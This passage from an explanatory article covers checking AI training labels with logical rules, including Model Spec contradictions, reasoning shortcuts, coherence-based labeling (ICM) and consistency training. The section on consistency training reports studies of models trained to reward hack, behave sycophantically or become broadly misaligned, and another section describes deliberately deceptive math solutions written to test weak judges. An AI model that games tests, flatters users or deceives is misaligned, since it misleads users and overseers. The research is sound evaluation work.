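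A language model then searched each group for inconsistencies. To report one, it had to describe a situation in which two rules apply and no answer obeys both, even after considering the document's examples and exceptions. The model reported 13 cases. The researchers confirmed five, and OpenAI started internal discussions in response. Nobody knows how many inconsistencies the search missed.

In one confirmed case, a user asks a chatbot to add comments to some code and return only the code, which contains a syntax error. The chatbot can't fix the error without breaking a rule against making changes the user didn't ask for, but another rule requires code that runs.

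An annotator who has to mark whether such an answer follows the Model Spec can't give a label that fits both rules. If "follows the spec" excludes both "makes unrequested changes" and "code doesn't run", a program will flag every "yes" for this request. Two annotators could also disagree about the answer and each cite a rule. The check for unusable labels described earlier wouldn't reveal the problem, because "follows the spec" is usable for other requests.

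In an earlier study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in the behavior of chatbots. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving accurate business advice. When OpenAI's five models gave very different answers, AI judges found that all five had failed to comply clearly with the Model Spec on 5.1% of requests, compared with 1.1% of requests chosen at random. If even very different answers all fail, it may be impossible to comply with the document on that request.

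Xie and colleagues object that this evidence is indirect. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and a contradiction that they all resolve the same way won't produce any disagreement. In the earlier study, three AI judges read the same document and the same answers, yet any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted a principle differently. Labels based on a constitution can therefore conflict even when no one has made a mistake.

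### Testing a rule before using it

A faulty rule flags correct labels every time an exception to it comes up. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are proper soft refusals that also partially comply. A rule that no answer can both refuse and partially comply would flag all 500, even if the annotators labeled them correctly.

The pattern of flags can help distinguish a faulty rule from faulty labels. Annotators' slips tend to be scattered across requests. If the flags cluster on one kind of request and affect nearly every annotator's labels, the likely causes are a bad rule, a bad classifier or instructions that everyone misread. Reading a few of the answers should show which.

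A developer can also test each rule on answers that reviewers have labeled carefully. The sample should contain only answers that could break the rule, which for "fully complies implies partially complies" are the answers that fully comply. If 300 randomly chosen answers of this kind include no exceptions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true exception rate is below 1%. With only 30 answers, the rate could still be as high as 10%.

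## Can labels satisfy every rule and still be wrong?

A single label can be wrong without breaking any rule, and so can a whole concept. Researchers who combine neural networks with logic call it a *reasoning shortcut* when a model satisfies all the rules but its concepts don't mean what the developer intended. The problem also affects newer methods that train language models on their own consistent answers instead of human labels.

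### Two concepts that trade places

Suppose a developer adds the label "violent content" for answers that encourage violence against others or explain how to commit it. Like self-harm content, violent content is always unsafe. Annotators have marked only whether each answer is unsafe, and the developer hopes a network can learn the two narrower concepts from those labels and the rules. The network classifies an answer as unsafe whenever it detects either kind of content.

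| Answer | Intended labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a method of self-harm | Self-harm content, unsafe | Violent content, unsafe |
| Explains how to attack someone | Violent content, unsafe | Self-harm content, unsafe |
| Gives a recipe | None | None |

A network that has swapped the two concepts still predicts "unsafe" correctly every time and breaks no rule. The mistake matters once the developer uses the narrower labels for anything other than predicting "unsafe". For example, if a new policy permits violent content in fiction, the network will let through stories that explain methods of self-harm.

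*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and red lights, so a car whose network mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. But an ambulance that uses the same network and is allowed to ignore red lights in emergencies may drive into pedestrians.

Human labels can have the same fault. If a software bug swaps the column headings "self-harm content" and "violent content", every record still satisfies the rules.

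A rule that the two kinds of content exclude each other wouldn't help, because it still holds after the network swaps them. A rule that involves only one of them can help. If annotators have also labeled self-harm instructions, which always imply self-harm content, the swapped network breaks that rule on every answer that contains such instructions. But if the developer instead adds "self-harm instructions" and "violent instructions", with a matching rule for each and labels for neither, the network can swap both pairs and still satisfy every rule.

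### Symmetric rules and trusted labels

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes shortcuts as symmetries in the rules. It counts the ways to match a network's outputs to the concept names without breaking a rule. If there is only one way, the rules determine what every concept means. If there are more, every way except the intended one is a shortcut.

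In one example, a network sorts images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 into four groups and has to name each group. The only rules are that the names of the first and fourth groups add up to 3, and that the names of the second and third do too. The intended names are 0, 1, 2, 3, but 0, 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 0 also work. Eight arrangements satisfy the rules, and seven of them are wrong.

Takemura and colleagues prove that rules can determine every concept only if every swap of two names breaks a rule, but this condition isn't enough. Suppose there are three groups, 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each name be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but shifting all of them by one, to 1, 2, 0, does not.

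A few trusted labels can settle the matter. In the four-digit example, learning that the first group is 0 leaves two arrangements, and learning that the second is 1 leaves only the intended one. In general, with r possible names and m arrangements that satisfy the rules, a developer needs

at least log_r(m) trusted labels, and at most one for each group whose name is in doubt

Here log₄(8) is 1.5, so the developer needs at least two labels and never more than four.

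For label checking, this suggests connecting easily confused concepts to different, well-labeled ones, and using trusted labels for concepts whose meaning the rules don't determine. If the rules form unconnected groups, each ambiguous group needs at least one trusted label. With human feedback, these numbers are minimums because the analysis assumes that each output has one fixed meaning. A text classifier might confuse self-harm with violence only in fiction, and a trusted label on an ordinary answer wouldn't reveal that confusion.

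Takemura and colleagues found shortcuts in all eight standard test problems they examined, which involved handwritten digits, visual puzzles and driving. In two of them, the shortcuts disappeared once the network had to use each name exactly once. A program then removed shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. The digit problems needed one or two fixes. One driving problem needed 21, one for each output, so its rules did almost nothing to determine the concepts, although the test used only a few artificial examples of them. Another driving problem was still ambiguous after 100 rounds, which is hard to explain because it also has only 21 outputs.

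### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, so a network can satisfy it by never predicting A. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this with handwritten digits. They removed the label from every 6 in the training data and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. With semantic loss, the rule-breaking penalty described earlier, the network never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it obeyed the rule perfectly without recognizing any of the 6s.

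Three other systems that use rules also recognized none of the 6s. Two others avoided the shortcut. DeepStochLog, which combines a network with a probabilistic grammar, recognized 98% of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognized 92%. On a second collection of digits, these figures fell to 57% and 42%.

In the running example, a network that answers "no" to all four labels breaks no rule. A developer should therefore count how often each rule's condition is true as well as how often the rule fails. If a classifier finds no self-harm instructions in thousands of answers to requests for them, the lack of violations may only mean that the classifier doesn't work.

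### Which remedies helped

Takemura and Inoue also tested whether more rules help, and found that it depended on the training method. Networks had to learn the digits 0 to 4 from the sums of four pairs. Their method and a system called NeurASP each identified 41% of the digits. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 raised this to 68% for their method and 97% for NeurASP, and with two more sums both exceeded 99%. Of the other two methods, semantic loss improved only from 19% to 27%, and DeepProbLog stayed below 1%.

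Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the examples, the training objective and the design of the network. In one test, networks learned to add two digits and saw every possible pair. Of those that did the task almost perfectly, 83–100% had learned a shortcut. When the researchers changed the design so that each network recognized the two digits separately, none learned a shortcut.

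It didn't work when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the networks recognized individual digits. Logic Tensor Networks is a system that gives rules degrees of truth. The balance penalty discourages a network from using some digits much more often than others, and the reconstruction penalty requires it to rebuild the image from its prediction.

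| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With a balance penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| With both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| With both and a reconstruction penalty | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The networks in the first row scored 85–99 on the sums, so accuracy on the main task did not reveal the problem. Trusted labels helped little on their own but a lot when combined with the balance penalty. However, that penalty would not suit human feedback well, because harmful answers are much rarer than harmless ones.

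Giving the networks a second task was more reliable. On a small set of digit pairs, networks that learned only to add scored zero on the digits, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored at least 98, because few wrong meanings fit both sums and products. For human feedback, the second task could be another set of labels that uses the same concepts in different rules.

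With real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71 on choosing the right action and 39 on the 21 concepts behind it, such as whether the road was clear. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60 but lowered the action score to 68. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had often wrongly marked the relevant concepts as absent, and the network learned to do the same. Labels meant to break a symmetry therefore need careful review too. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, conclude that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require extensive annotation is still an open problem.

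### Searching for coherent labels

Language models have an advantage over these networks because they are trained on enormous amounts of text in which people use words like "true" and "harmful". Consistency might therefore be enough to pick out the intended concept. A 2022 method called CCS (contrast-consistent search) searches inside a language model for a feature that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so do many other features. As with the error-rate estimates described earlier, a solution also satisfies the rule equally well when all its values are reversed.

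Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a language model can predict from one another and that also obey simple rules. It tries to maximize

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The weight α starts at 50. One rule is that two different answers to a question can't both be true, and another is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The search takes five steps and repeats the last four:

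1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other labeled examples.
4. If two labels contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which is lower for larger drops and later rounds.

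The repair step is necessary because contradictions have little effect on the score. With α at 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about nine points, while a contradiction subtracts two.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after training on ICM's labels and on labels from other sources. For the third task, the correct answer is the majority vote of four people.

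| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | Correct labels | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? | Correct labels | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | One human label per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct labels | 80.5% | 79.7% |

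CCS did much worse on the first three tasks, at 67%, 63% and 53%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 preference pairs and train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Another reward model scored the assistants, so the test didn't measure what people would prefer.

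The blog task also shows that human labels can be consistent but often wrong. Five annotators labeled 48 training examples without ever breaking the rule against contradictory comparisons, yet only 53.8% of their labels were correct.

Removing the logical rules made ICM's results for true answers only moderately worse. In the comparisons of helpfulness, removing them almost always led the search to give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM's success comes mostly from mutual predictability and that the rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

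They also made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had its errors placed at random. Models trained on these labels did worse, probably because ICM's errors fit how the model already represents the concept. That fit helps with training but would make the errors harder to find, since a classifier built on the same model would tend to produce the same errors.

### When the model has a different concept in mind

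ICM fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. The instructions were only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Safety policies contain preferences like this. OpenAI's, for example, ranks answers with US-specific resources lower. A language model that hasn't been given the policy might well prefer those answers, and a coherence check could then flag the annotators who followed the policy.

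Labels can also match a more prominent concept instead of the one the developer asked for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods that use no labels, or only labels for easy examples, on political statements. When the instructions asked whether each statement was factually correct, all but one method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a set of online comments, labels for sexually explicit content usually matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicit content. These are reasoning shortcuts too, and simple consistency rules wouldn't detect them, because labels based on political leaning can be as consistent as labels based on truth.

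### When coherence should track the truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

coherence = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ given y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ given y₁ and y₂) + …

ICM is slightly different because it predicts each label from all the others. In an example about sauces, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But only 17.5% of people choose mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, while 30% choose mayonnaise on both. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise for both foods.

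Coherence is the negative of the number of bits needed to describe the answers. The theory favors answers with short descriptions for the same reason that statisticians prefer simple models. The length of a description depends on the language model, so the method should work when the probabilities the model assigns are close to those of the process that produces the correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for a method that also has N trusted labels, drawn at random, and balances agreement with them against coherence. If the model needs B bits to describe all the correct answers, then with 95% confidence

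accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4B + 11.5) / N)

If there are 2,000 answers and the model gives each correct label a probability of 90% after seeing the labels before it, B is about 304. With 2,000 trusted labels, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 22%, and with 1,000 it guarantees nothing. If the model can only guess, as with the poems about the sun, each label adds one bit to B, and the formula needs more than 8,000 trusted labels to guarantee anything.

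The theorem therefore supports choosing a well-matched model, but it doesn't assure accuracy in practice. Qiu and colleagues say that a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't make a method the best in practice. They offer only a conjecture about coherence without any trusted labels, which is closer to what ICM does. The theory also treats whatever process generated the data as correct. If a model has learned from annotators who share a misreading, the misreading will look coherent.

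In a small experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly answered 100 math questions, using its answers to some of them as examples for the others. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. When each round relied entirely on the previous round's answers, the process sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. Mixing in predictions based on the starting examples reduced this problem.

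In another experiment, closer to label checking, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of related math problems. A much smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them separately. But the honest solutions did better on a measure of how much the solutions in each group helped predict one another. Judging related answers together can therefore expose errors that a weak judge misses when it judges each one alone.

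### Training for consistency can strengthen bad behavior

*Consistency training* goes further and changes the model so that it agrees with itself, for example across different wordings of a question. It usually needs no human labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They first trained 108 models to misbehave in one of four ways:

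- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in a test, such as writing code that works only for the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** broadly harmful behavior that develops after narrow training, for example on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** judging restaurant reviews by irrelevant cues.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem.

They then applied consistency training and measured the change. The last two columns of the table show the methods with the largest effects. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue, such as the user's own wrong solution. Activation consistency training teaches the model to keep its internal activations the same with and without the cue.

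| Behavior | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change, activation method | Average change, answer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable behavior and strengthens stable behavior. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

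The mechanism is less certain. They proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases bad behavior if worse answers tend to score higher. In most of their data, the score had little connection with bad behavior, so this can't explain the main effects. Training models on their own most likely answers also reduced reward hacking by 7 points, so part of that improvement did not come from consistency. This training left sycophancy almost unchanged, while a method in which models revise their own drafts raised it by 8 points.

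Consistency training increased sycophancy by 20 points on average in models without earlier training on human feedback, but hardly at all in models that had it. Earlier studies in which the same methods reduced sycophancy started with models that usually answered neutral questions properly. All the misbehavior in these tests was artificial, and AI judges scored much of it.

If labels behave the same way, training for consistency would tend to remove slips, which vary from one answer to the next, but would preserve or strengthen a misreading that annotators apply every time. No one has tested this on human labels, but it fits the results for ICM, whose remaining errors seem to reflect the model's own concepts.

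### Contradictions are better evidence than consistency

If a rule has no exceptions, a contradiction proves that at least one label is wrong. A lack of contradictions proves much less, and how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose 10% of records contain an error and no correct record breaks a rule:

| Source of the errors | Wrong records that break a rule | Error rate among records that pass |
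|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | 60% | 4.3% |
| A shared misreading | 5% | 9.5% |

Passing the check cuts the chance of an error by more than half when the errors are slips, but hardly changes it when they come from a shared misreading, even though 99.5% of the records pass in that case.

The same is true of a language model's judgments of coherence. They can help flag human labels that conflict with the labels on similar answers, as in the HH-RLHF test described earlier. But a program that replaced every flagged label with the more coherent one would also overwrite correct labels that follow an unusual policy, and it would leave the most consistent errors in place. The data would then pass the same check almost perfectly, however many errors remained.
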